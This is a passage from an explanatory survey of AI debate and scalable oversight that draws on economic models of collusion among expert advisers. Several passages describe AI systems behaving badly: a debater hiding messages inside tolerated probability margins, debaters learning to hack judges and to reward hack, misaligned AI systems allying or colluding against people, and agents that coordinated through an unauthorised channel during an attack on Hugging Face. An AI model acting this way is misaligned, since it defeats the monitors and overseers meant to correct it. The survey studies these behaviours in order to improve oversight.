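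The positive result also assumes that A can answer the sub-claims correctly and can find an argument that isn't too sensitive, if one exists. All parties must accept the rule that combines the sub-claims, such as following the majority of papers. The theory also takes the human judge's answers as the standard of truth, so by definition she cannot be wrong.

### A judge who makes mistakes

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop that last assumption. They study a person who questions a single AI system and checks its answers one small step at a time. More checks make her less likely to accept a false claim but give her more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

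Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and the judge wrongly fails a true one in 2% of checks. After five checks, she accepts 3% of false claims and 90% of true ones. After ten, she accepts only 0.1% of false claims, but also fewer true ones, 82%.

Small steps still help if they are much easier than the whole task. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a person with a fixed amount of effort can verify the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) reliably enough with five small random checks, but not by doing the full multiplication. The example assumes each task's difficulty rather than measuring it. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

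### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even when the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater may have influenced her other beliefs. For example, a system that truthfully argues that a bridge is safe can choose, from many true facts, the ones that make a particular contractor look good.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this freedom in a form of doubly-efficient debate. A states a probability for each step of a computation, and B can challenge any of these figures. The judge then estimates the challenged probability herself and rules against A only if A's figure is off by more than a set margin.

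A can exploit the margin. If the true probability is 50% and the margin is 2 points, A can report 51% to signal one thing and 49% to signal another. Each report carries very little information, but Holland and colleagues show that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while A remains likely to win. They propose that B should also look for persistent deviations across several rounds, which limits this signalling but gives the judge more work.

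The result assumes that A has some aim besides winning. It also measures the information in the transcript, whether or not the judge notices it. So it shows that a correct verdict doesn't rule out hidden messages, but not that they would mislead a human judge.

### Early experiments and their baseline

Most experiments use much looser debates than the theory describes. The systems exchange a few short arguments in ordinary language and don't have to split a claim into smaller ones. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may question that system. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time.

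Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In a similar setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and found that, when nothing was hidden from them, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer without a debate. This suggests that some of the early gains came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

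### Judges who already have strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the subject and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources. Participants judged a claim, exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI systems and then judged it again. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

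| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The final 10-point difference between debate and consultancy is statistically significant, as is the 15-point difference for people with mainstream views. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics is not significant (p = 0.2), although one figure caption in the paper lists it as significant.

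Debate helped people with mainstream views mainly by making them less likely to abandon right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Participants' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25.

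AI judges also did better with debate than with consultancy. GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates, about as often as the human judges. When Rahman and colleagues gave it personas that matched the participants' backgrounds and beliefs, and told the debaters about these personas, it was right in 78.5%.

### Is a forced consultant a fair comparison?

If a consultant argues for a randomly assigned answer, a judge who always believes it will be right only half the time. A real AI system would normally give the answer it thought best, and on many questions that answer would usually be right. As a better comparison, Roger (2024) proposed open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

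The COVID-19 results show how much this could matter. If we combine the sessions that Rahman and colleagues report separately, participants gave the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant defended it, but only 37% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong one. If they had responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own answer, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would have served them better than debate did, though they might have responded differently.

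Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used the more demanding comparison. They recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read arguments for both answers before talking to the model, and the rest only talked to the model. Reading the arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

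Assigning each consultant an answer to defend gives an experiment as many wrong consultants as right ones, and it represents an adviser whose aims are unrelated to the truth. But even if debate outperforms such a consultant, that doesn't show it would outperform a generally reliable adviser.

### People gained from debate, and most AI judges did not

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people across five conditions. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. The statements covered 10 little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The researchers selected participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

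In the main debate condition, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy had no significant effect; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. In another condition, participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but this was not significantly better than chance.

The main result is weaker evidence for debate than it first appears. The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. If the debate had only made them guess at random, their accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points, to 50%. Random guessing would also produce at least 53 right answers about one time in eleven.

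A significant gain in one group but not in the other also doesn't establish that debate beats consultancy. The two groups finished 9 points apart. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that size, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The COVID-19 study is stronger evidence on this comparison because it had many more sessions and its two groups began at similar levels.

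Here too, more confident participants were right more often. Across the main debate condition and one in which people went on to discuss their answers in groups, participants were right 61% of the time after the debate, while those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, with mixed results.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
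| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Most of these judges already knew the answers, which left little room for improvement. Carro and colleagues therefore repeated the test after instructing the judges to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. Accuracy then rose significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50% to 60%, and for GPT-4o, from 54% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve, and its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when it had been told to hold the false belief. Some judges may have only been following the instruction, so this test is weaker evidence of how an AI system revises a belief of its own.

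The statements were also quite simple, and no outside experts checked them. They tested knowledge of facts more than the ability to follow long arguments, which debate is meant to make manageable.

### A critic the judge is willing to check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoided forced positions. A strong AI model proposed a solution to a problem and argued for it. A critic, run on the same model, then decided whether to agree. A weaker AI judge, which could see the problem and the solution, had to say whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which had the same proposer but no critic.

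The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with answers a computer could check. The score, macro-F1, averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
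| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, the critic helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. The rate of these mistakes fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

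Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions, and that the judge has to treat the criticism as a claim to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Since neither requirement was met in those two pairings, the experiment can't show which one matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

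A single independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's first response reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate.

In the auditor's debate, every round halves the part of the list still in dispute, but a proposer and critic who argue freely about a whole program don't have to narrow their dispute. The experiment is good evidence that a second opinion helps, but it doesn't test the step-by-step mechanism on which the theory relies.

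### Debaters trained to win

The theory concerns systems trained to win debates, whereas the recent experiments described above instructed existing models to debate. Training might make honest debaters better at exposing lies, or it might teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call judge hacking.

Carro and colleagues review early evidence of both. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that training models to debate against copies of themselves improved judges' accuracy. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and got more accurate mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings.

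### Letting the experts change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether the experts should be opponents. In their alternative, two AI systems that have reached different answers look for the crux, the specific point their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker AI judge then gives the final answer.

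The test used 620 difficult academic questions that exactly one of the two systems had initially answered correctly. The accuracies are averages over two pairs of systems, three sets of questions and two weak judges.

| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

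Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, significantly so in eight. Debate also did worse on average than two consultants who never responded to each other. When two systems have chosen their own answers and one system is wrong, requiring both to defend their answers to the end seems to make poor use of what they know.

But the judge adds very little to disagreement resolution. The two systems reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in one check the judge accepted all but two of 607 agreements. The final accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how accurate the systems' joint answers are. If the judge had always followed the better system in each pair, she would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with disagreement resolution, but she would have needed to know which system was better.

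Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depends on having a weak judge. In a comparison with one pair of systems, it beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about 3 points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can follow a complicated dispute and learn from it.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both systems follow their instructions and reason reliably. Even under that assumption, the systems sometimes agreed on the wrong answer, which they call an agreement trap. When the systems' positions are fixed, the judge can at least see that the answer is in dispute, but she loses that warning once they agree. A judge who accepts nearly every agreement would also accept a false answer that two dishonest systems had agreed on.

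## When the experts collude

If two experts agree on the same false report, the decision maker sees no disagreement and has nothing to check. Suppose the programme needs 50 million, but the first of the two programme heads wants 60 million and the second wants 70 million. The minister will budget the lower of the two figures they report. If the heads meet beforehand and agree to say 60 million, she budgets 60 million. The first head gets the budget he wants, and the second gets 10 million closer to his.

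They don't need a binding contract. If the second head reported more than 60 million, the budget would stay the same, and if he reported less, it would fall. The first head already has his ideal budget. An agreement to say 70 million would not last, because the first head would go back to 60 million. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if nobody who joins it would gain by breaking it. In 1987, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced the concept of a coalition-proof equilibrium, which no self-enforcing agreement can upset.

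The two heads are now in effect a single biased adviser. The minister knows their joint figure is biased but cannot correct for the bias, just as she could not with a single adviser's figure.

The official and the head can't make such a deal about a single budget, because any change that pleases one of them displeases the other.

### Which experts have a lie they all prefer

In *Eliciting information from a committee*, Zapechelnyuk (2013) studied a decision maker who sets the rules for a committee of informed experts, knowing that they will collude in what they disclose. He found that, under fairly general conditions, she can obtain full disclosure if and only if the outcome is Pareto undominated for the experts. With squared losses, this means no other outcome would be better for all of them.

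For squared losses, one can infer from the theorem which groups of experts pass this test. Let d be a shift in the decision away from the one that is best for the decision maker. It changes expert i's loss from |bᵢ|² to |d − bᵢ|². Suppose there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, for which the weighted average of the biases is zero. Then

w₁|d − b₁|² + … + wₙ|d − bₙ|² = w₁|b₁|² + … + wₙ|bₙ|² + |d|²

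Any shift therefore raises the weighted average of the experts' losses, so at least one expert is worse off and has reason to refuse. If no such weights exist, a small shift in some direction would benefit every expert. The decision maker's ideal must therefore lie in the convex hull of the experts' ideals. Collina and colleagues applied the same geometric idea to AI companies' payoffs.

In one dimension, the minister's ideal has to lie between the two experts' ideals, as it does with the official and the head. With more dimensions, the condition is much harder for two experts to meet. Roads need 20 million and railways need 30 million, but the roads chief wants 10 million extra for roads, and the head of the transport department wants 10 million extra for each. When the minister asked each adviser a different question, neither gained by lying alone. Both gain if they lie together. If the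 department head says that roads need 30 million and the roads chief gives the total as 65 million, the minister budgets 30 million for roads and 35 million for railways. The roads chief's loss then falls from 100 to 25, and the department head's falls from 200 to 25.

Any two biased experts who suit the minister's scheme have some lie that they would both prefer to the truth. Two biased experts can lack such a lie only if their biases point in exactly opposite directions, and in that case she can't learn everything by asking them separate questions.

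Three experts can meet the condition if their ideals surround hers. For example, she could add a treasury official who wants 10 million less for roads and 5 million less for railways than she does. Any shift that pleased both of the others would hurt him. An official who only wanted 10 million less for railways would not be enough, because all three experts would then be better off with 4 million too much for roads and 2 million too little for railways. That shift would reduce their losses from 100, 200 and 100 to 40, 180 and 80.

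The minister's rules must also let a single expert who objects block a lie told by the others. If she followed the majority, the roads chief and the department head could outvote the official by agreeing on the same false figures.

The two transport advisers would still find it hard to keep their agreement. Once the department head has said that roads need 30 million, the roads chief does better to give the total as 60 million instead of 65 million, because railways then get exactly what he wants. If the department head expects the roads chief to say 60 million, the department head does better to say that roads need 25 million. These adjustments lead back to the truthful answers, the only pair that neither adviser would want to change. The two programme heads need only a conversation to collude, but the transport advisers also need some way of holding each other to the joint lie, such as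 the prospect of advising together again.

### Lies that cost something

In *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, Vaccari (2022) asks how to consult experts who can talk to each other beforehand but can't make binding promises. In his model, the experts know the state exactly, the decision maker has only two possible actions, and a lie takes more resources the further it is from the truth. For instance, a manager who inflates a project's value has to divert staff from useful work to fabricate the data. Vaccari calls a way of consulting experts efficient if it leads to the right decision without anyone using resources to lie.

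Suppose the minister has to approve or reject a project, and should approve it if it is worth at least zero. The head gains 6 points from approval and the official gains 6 points from rejection, whatever the project is worth. Each of them loses 1 point for every million by which they misstate its value.

If the minister consults only the head and believes him, he will lie about a project worth −2 million, because he loses 3 points by saying it is worth 1 million but gains 6. She could protect herself by approving only projects that he says are worth at least 6 million, since he would lose more than 6 points by making that claim about a project worth less than zero. But a head with a project worth 2 million would then have to exaggerate by 4 million to get it approved. She would make the right decisions, but he would waste effort exaggerating.

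Suppose she asks two heads separately and rejects the project whenever their figures differ. Neither can gain by lying alone, so both telling the truth is an equilibrium. But if they can talk beforehand, they can agree to say that the project worth −2 million is worth 1 million. Each then earns 3 points after subtracting what he loses by lying. Neither will back out, because she would reject the project if their reports differed.

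Hearing the two heads in turn doesn't help. Once the first has said 1 million, the second earns 3 points by repeating the lie and nothing by contradicting it.

She can't keep the official and the head honest by hearing them separately either. Suppose the head says that the project is worth 1 million and the official says −1 million. If she approves projects when they disagree like this, the head will lie about projects worth −1 million. If she rejects them, the official will lie about projects worth 1 million. If she were setting a budget, she could sometimes choose an amount that punished both possible liars, but approval and rejection each reward one of them. Adding more experts on each side makes a truthful equilibrium possible, but Vaccari shows that the experts on one side can break it by lying together.

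### The second speaker's burden of proof

The arrangement that still works is one Vaccari calls public advocacy. The minister hears two opposed experts in turn, and the second knows what the first said. Suppose the head speaks first. If he says the project is worth less than zero, she rejects it whatever the official says, because the head has argued against his own interest. If he says it is worth zero or more, she approves it unless the official reports a value of −6 million or less.

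An official who wanted to block a project worth 2 million would have to misstate its value by at least 8 million, which would lose him 8 points and gain him 6. He therefore has no reason to block a good project. But if the project is worth −2 million and the head claims that it is worth 1 million, the official can block it by reporting −6 million, which loses him 4 points and gains him 6. The head then loses points for lying and the project is still blocked, so he does better to be honest.

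When the head is honest, the official can be honest too. Both say that the project is worth −2 million, and neither pays anything. The head doesn't lie because he expects the exaggerated objection if he does, so the minister never has to hear it.

Vaccari says the official must prove his case "beyond a reasonable doubt". The official's objection counts only if he would have lost by raising it against a good project. Krishna and Morgan's self-serving test is similar, but it fails when the second speaker is an extremist. In Vaccari's model the official always wants rejection, yet some of his objections are believable because lying itself leaves him worse off.

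The burden works only because the official hears the head first. If they reported separately, the official wouldn't know whether he needed to exaggerate. He would have to report a value of −6 million for a project worth −2 million even when the head was honest, and would lose 4 points by doing so. It doesn't matter which of the two speaks first. If the official did, the burden would fall on the head.

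No lie would benefit both the official and the head, because one of them loses whenever the minister changes her decision. Vaccari compares simple arrangements that differ only in whether the experts are opposed and whether they hear each other. Of these, only public advocacy is both efficient and safe from collusion.

### How far the result reaches

Public advocacy depends on a moderate cost of lying. If lying were free, the official could claim −6 million about any project. If lying cost more than an expert could gain from it, every arrangement would produce the truth.

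The result also depends on the minister having only two actions to choose from. Vaccari notes that private reports from opposed experts might work as well if she could choose from a continuous range and commit to an extreme response when the reports differed. The experts must also know the state. If they observe it with error, the minister may want to hear from more of them to combine what they know, and no arrangement can guarantee the right decision.

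She also has to set the burden correctly, so she needs to know something about the official's stake and how much he loses by lying. Suppose he gains 8 points from rejection when she thinks he gains 6. He then gains by reporting −6 million about a project worth 1 million, because the lie loses him only 7 points. If he gains only 4 points from rejection, he won't give up 5 points to block a project worth −1 million, so the head can safely lie about it.

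Side payments would be another way around public advocacy. Suppose the head claims that the project worth −2 million just breaks even, which loses him 2 points, and then offers the official 3 points not to object. The official would earn only 2 points by objecting, since he would gain 6 but spend 4 proving his case. He accepts, the minister approves the project, and the head is left with 1 point instead of none. The more the official would have to spend on proof, the smaller the payment needed to keep him from objecting.

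### Making bribes expensive

If outsiders can bribe experts, the decision maker may have reason to consult extra experts who add no information. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, consider a firm that wants a project approved and a committee whose members all know the project's social value. The members share the decision maker's aims, apart from their interest in bribes, so she would need only one of them if there were no threat of bribery.

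Suppose the project's value to society is equally likely to be anything between −£1 million and £1 million, and approval is worth £3 million to the firm. An expert values a pound in bribes as much as a pound of social value. The firm doesn't know the project's social value, and it pays the bribe only if the project goes ahead.

A £1 million bribe to a single expert makes approval certain and leaves the firm with £2 million, compared with the £1.5 million it could expect without bribery. If the minister appoints three experts and requires all of them to approve, the firm has to bribe each of them. Bribes of £1 million each would use up its entire gain, and smaller bribes don't raise the chance of approval enough to pay for themselves. With two experts, some bribery would still be profitable.

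The unanimity rule is essential because it makes the firm buy every vote. Name-Correa and Yildirim also find that if there are enough potential members, the minister can deter bribes by keeping the members' names secret, because the firm then risks bribing experts who aren't on the committee.

### Investigators who are paid to agree

Collusion also changes the case for hiring several investigators. Dewatripont and Tirole's minister could base her advocates' pay only on her decision. In *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise*, Gromb and Martimort (2007) let pay depend on what the experts report and whether the project succeeds. The experts have no stake in the project, but the minister can't see whether they have done the work, and they can report anything.

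Suppose half of all projects succeed. Two separate tests are available, and each gives the right answer 80% of the time and costs £10,000 in effort. The minister wants to go ahead only if both are favourable. If one expert runs both tests, he will be tempted to run only one and claim two favourable results, since a second test might contradict the first. The cheapest contract that prevents this pays him, on average, £200,000 more than his costs.

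If two experts run one test each, she can check their reports against each other. She pays each expert about £52,000 if both reports are favourable and the project succeeds, about £42,000 if both are unfavourable, and nothing otherwise. An expert who hasn't run his test is less likely to match his colleague's report. Each now expects only about £21,000 above his costs, so two experts are much cheaper than one.

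But the experts can agree to skip the tests and both advise against the project. Each then collects £42,000 for no work, twice his expected profit from being honest. The minister can also cheat. If both tests are unfavourable, she owes each expert £42,000. She can secretly pay one of them slightly more than that to report a favourable result. The reports then conflict, she owes the other expert nothing, and she still rejects the project.

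Gromb and Martimort examine how she should change the contracts to prevent such deals.

| Who can collude | Better arrangement |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | two experts |
| The experts, before they run the tests | two experts |
| The experts, after they have the results | depends on the circumstances |
| The minister and one expert | two experts |
| The experts with each other, and the minister with one of them | one expert |

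When the experts can collude with each other and the minister can collude with one of them, she can no longer base pay on whether the reports agree. Two experts can act as one, but she can still bribe one to betray the other. The contracts have to guard against this danger, which a single expert doesn't face. If she published all the reports, she could not secretly change one, and hiring two experts would again be better in some circumstances, even if they could collude with each other.

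### A coalition that improves advice

Collusion can help the decision maker when each expert knows something different. The programme heads know the same figure, so she can compare their reports. By contrast, Martimort and Semenov (2008), in *The Informational Effects of Competition and Collusion in Legislative Politics*, study interest groups that each know only their own preferred policy. The legislature commits in advance to a rule for turning the groups' reports into policy, and it can't pay the groups.

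Suppose a legislature is setting a fuel tax, and each of two haulage groups has a preferred rate that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120 pence. The legislature wants to set the tax at the average of the two preferred rates. If one group wants 40 pence and the other 60 pence, the best tax is 50 pence. But if the legislature averages their reports, the second group can report 80 pence and get the 60 pence it wants.

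If the groups form a coalition and tell each other the truth, they will settle on 50 pence as the best compromise. This is also what the legislature wants, so it can let the coalition set the tax.

Now suppose the legislature wants the tax to be 20 pence above the groups' average, for the benefit of the wider public. The coalition will ask for a rate 20 pence too low. The legislature can impose a minimum rate, and the best one is 60 pence. But it then makes no use of the groups' information when their average is below 60 pence, and sets the tax 20 pence too low when their average is above that.

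If the groups report separately, the legislature can adopt the higher of the two rates. Neither group gains by lying, because the group that wants the higher rate gets it and the other can't lower it. The higher rate is on average 20 pence above the midpoint of the two, so this simple rule suits the legislature well.

| What the legislature wants | One fixed rate, typical error | Separate reports, typical error | Coalition, typical error |
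| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The groups' average | 24 pence | 12 pence | 0 |
| 20 pence above the average | 24 pence | 14 pence | 17 pence |

In the first row, the rule for separate reports is to adopt the median of the two reports and 60 pence. Martimort and Semenov find the same pattern more generally. A coalition is better than competition when the groups' interests are close to the legislature's, and worse when they are further apart.

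A coalition can be the best arrangement only if it is "strong", meaning that its members can credibly share their information. If the groups exaggerate to each other as they would to the legislature, their coalition is weak. A decision maker who hears from a joint body therefore needs to know whether its members were honest with one another, as well as how far their shared interest is from hers.

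### Collusion among AI systems

If people use some AI systems to check others, the systems might collude against them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers can readily avoid this, even with systems far more capable than people, because whether collusion succeeds depends on conditions that developers can control. He does not assume that any single system is trustworthy. He defended the argument again in 2022 and adapted it for a more recent essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

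| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
| --- | --- |
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector can ruin it |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information passes through a few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that other systems can observe | Single decisions that are hard to observe |
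| The systems all know their situation | The systems lack shared knowledge of it |

Drexler argues that good engineering tends to create the conditions on the right anyway. A developer who wants reliable answers will have several different systems propose solutions and others look for faults. She will often use fixed models that don't remember earlier problems, and give each system only the information it needs for its task.

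These conditions depend on one another. Suppose ten critics each have a 20% chance of exposing a false answer, and one exposure is enough. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 89%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is still 20%. Adding more systems also doesn't remove a lie that benefits all of them, just as a hundred programme heads could agree on a padded budget as easily as two.

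Critics of this approach doubt that different aims will keep experts from colluding. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* objects to the idea of playing artificial general intelligences (systems with broad abilities) off against one another. It argues that even if their aims conflict with each other's as well as with people's, they might ally against people.

The objection works the same way as the deal between the roads chief and the department head. Suppose two systems have unrelated aims, and people will shut both down if either exposes the other. Each might prefer a 50% chance of getting everything it wants over being shut down, so both could gain from a deal at people's expense. Only directly opposed aims would rule this out. Very capable systems might also predict each other's behaviour well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages, so limiting their communication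 would offer less protection.

Drexler has replied that his argument does not require any limit on the systems' intelligence. He argues that collusion is fragile under conditions that are natural to create. The theory of expert advice supports part of each position. A deal that all the systems prefer may exist, as the critics say, but the systems still have to keep to it. The transport advisers' deal fell apart because each gained by breaking it, whereas the programme heads' deal held. Developers would therefore need to ensure that a system gains by exposing a lie even when it expects the others to stay silent. They choose what to reward in training, but a system may learn aims other than those they rewarded.

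Debate between AI systems meets few of Drexler's conditions. It uses only two systems, which are often copies of the same model, and each reads everything the other writes. Its main protection against collusion is that the debaters' rewards are directly opposed, and that protection fails if both have goals other than a favorable verdict.

Restrictions on communication can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents had coordinated over several days through an unauthorised shared channel. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, writes that about 1,200 agents had used such a channel, although each was running in a separate environment.

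The incident bears on the condition that information passes only through limited channels. A developer who runs AI systems separately can't assume that they are unable to communicate, and a decision maker needs evidence that they haven't communicated before treating their matching answers as independent confirmation. The incident does not test whether advisers would collude if their developers had given them opposed aims, because these agents were not such advisers.

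## Experts who share a bias or make the same mistakes

Experts can give the same wrong answer without having spoken to each other. Two programme heads might each pad a spending figure because both want a larger budget. Two honest advisers might both overstate the need because they relied on the same faulty forecast of building costs. Or a minister might mistake an adviser secretly paid by a contractor for a neutral one. These problems need different remedies. Rewarding an adviser for exposing a padded figure can work if he knows it is padded, but it won't correct a faulty forecast that everyone believes.

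### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Suppose ten honest advisers each estimate the programme's need with a typical error of 10 million. If their errors are independent, the average of the ten estimates has a typical error of 3.2 million. Averaging helps because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel, but it doesn't reduce an error that all ten advisers share.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed this loss by converting a panel into an equivalent number of independent experts. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, ρ, the panel is worth

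n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. The correlation is 0 if one adviser's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if all the errors are identical. In the simplest case, each error is the sum of a part common to everyone and a private part, and ρ is the common part's share of the variance (the average squared error).

With a typical error of 10 million, each adviser's variance is 100 (in squared millions). If ρ is 0.6, the common part accounts for 60 of this and the private part for 40. Averaging ten figures divides the private part by ten but leaves the common part unchanged, so the variance falls to 60 + 4 = 64, about the same as averaging 1.6 independent advisers. No number of advisers can bring the variance below 60, so a panel with this correlation can never be more accurate than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent advisers.

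When advisers share a bias or make the same mistake, their figures differ only by their private errors, so agreement between them is misleading. A minister who assumes their errors are independent will take closely matching figures as a sign of accuracy.

| Correlation ρ | Typical spread of the ten figures | Error of the average she would infer | Actual error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
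| 0 | 10 million | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |
| 0.6 | 6.3 million | 2.0 million | 8.0 million |
| 0.9 | 3.2 million | 1.0 million | 9.5 million |

As the correlation rises, the figures agree more closely and their average gets worse.

She may therefore do better with a less accurate second adviser who works differently. If the second adviser also has a typical error of 10 million, and the two advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, her error falls to 8.9 million. If the second adviser has a typical error of 12 million but the errors are independent, her error falls to 7.7 million, provided she weights the two figures correctly.

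If the second adviser's typical error is 20 million and the correlation is 0.5, the best weight on his figure is zero. At a correlation of 0.8 the best weight is negative, because his figure is then more useful as a sign of the error both advisers have made than as an estimate of the need. To calculate these weights, the minister has to know ρ, which she can estimate only from earlier cases in which the truth became known.

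### Experts who each hold a piece of the evidence

When experts share a bias and all know the state exactly, consulting a second one adds little to what the decision maker can learn from the first. If each has separate, imperfect evidence, she would like to hear from all of them, but their shared bias can stop her from learning anything.

Wolinsky (1999), in *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts*, studied experts who share preferences that differ significantly from the decision maker's. In a hypothetical example, six scientists each run a trial of a vaccine, and each trial is equally likely to succeed or fail. If S trials succeed, approving the vaccine is worth S − 3.1 to the minister and S − 4.2 to each scientist, and rejecting it is worth zero to everyone. The minister therefore wants to approve it if at least four trials succeed, while the more cautious scientists want at least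 five successes. With no information, she would expect three successes and reject it.

Suppose the scientists report honestly and the minister approves the vaccine if four report success. A scientist whose trial succeeded can change her decision only if exactly three of the others succeeded too. Four successes are enough for her but too few for him, so he reports a failure. The others reason the same way. Cabau and Li (2022), in *Verifiability and effective persuasion*, restate Wolinsky's model and prove that in every equilibrium the minister makes the decision she would have made without advice, because whatever she has heard from the others, a success that is just enough to persuade her is not enough for the scientist reporting it.

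Letting the scientists confer helps. If all six meet, they recommend approval after five or six successes, and she follows their recommendation. She then approves the vaccine 11% of the time, compared with 34% if she could see every result.

She does better still if she splits them into two groups of three who cannot talk to each other, and approves only if both groups recommend it. A group with two successes knows that its recommendation matters only if the other group also says yes. In that case the other group has at least two successes, and 2.25 on average. The expected total is then 4.25, which is just enough for the scientists, so the group recommends approval. The minister now approves the vaccine 25% of the time, always with at least four successes. When there are exactly four, the scientists would have blocked approval if all six had met.

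Wolinsky also concludes, more generally, that restricting communication to certain groups can bring out more information than letting everyone confer. If the decision maker can commit to a rule in advance, she can sometimes get her preferred outcome in all but one state.

How much the scientists reveal also depends on what they can prove. In Wolinsky's model, they can prove a success but can also hide it. Cabau and Li consider the reverse case, where a scientist can prove a failure but cannot fake one. Full revelation is then an equilibrium. A scientist whose trial failed wants to show it, because he prefers rejection whenever his report affects the decision, and one whose trial succeeded has no failure to show. Evidence that supports the experts' own bias is therefore the useful kind here, because the minister can infer a success when a scientist shows no failure.
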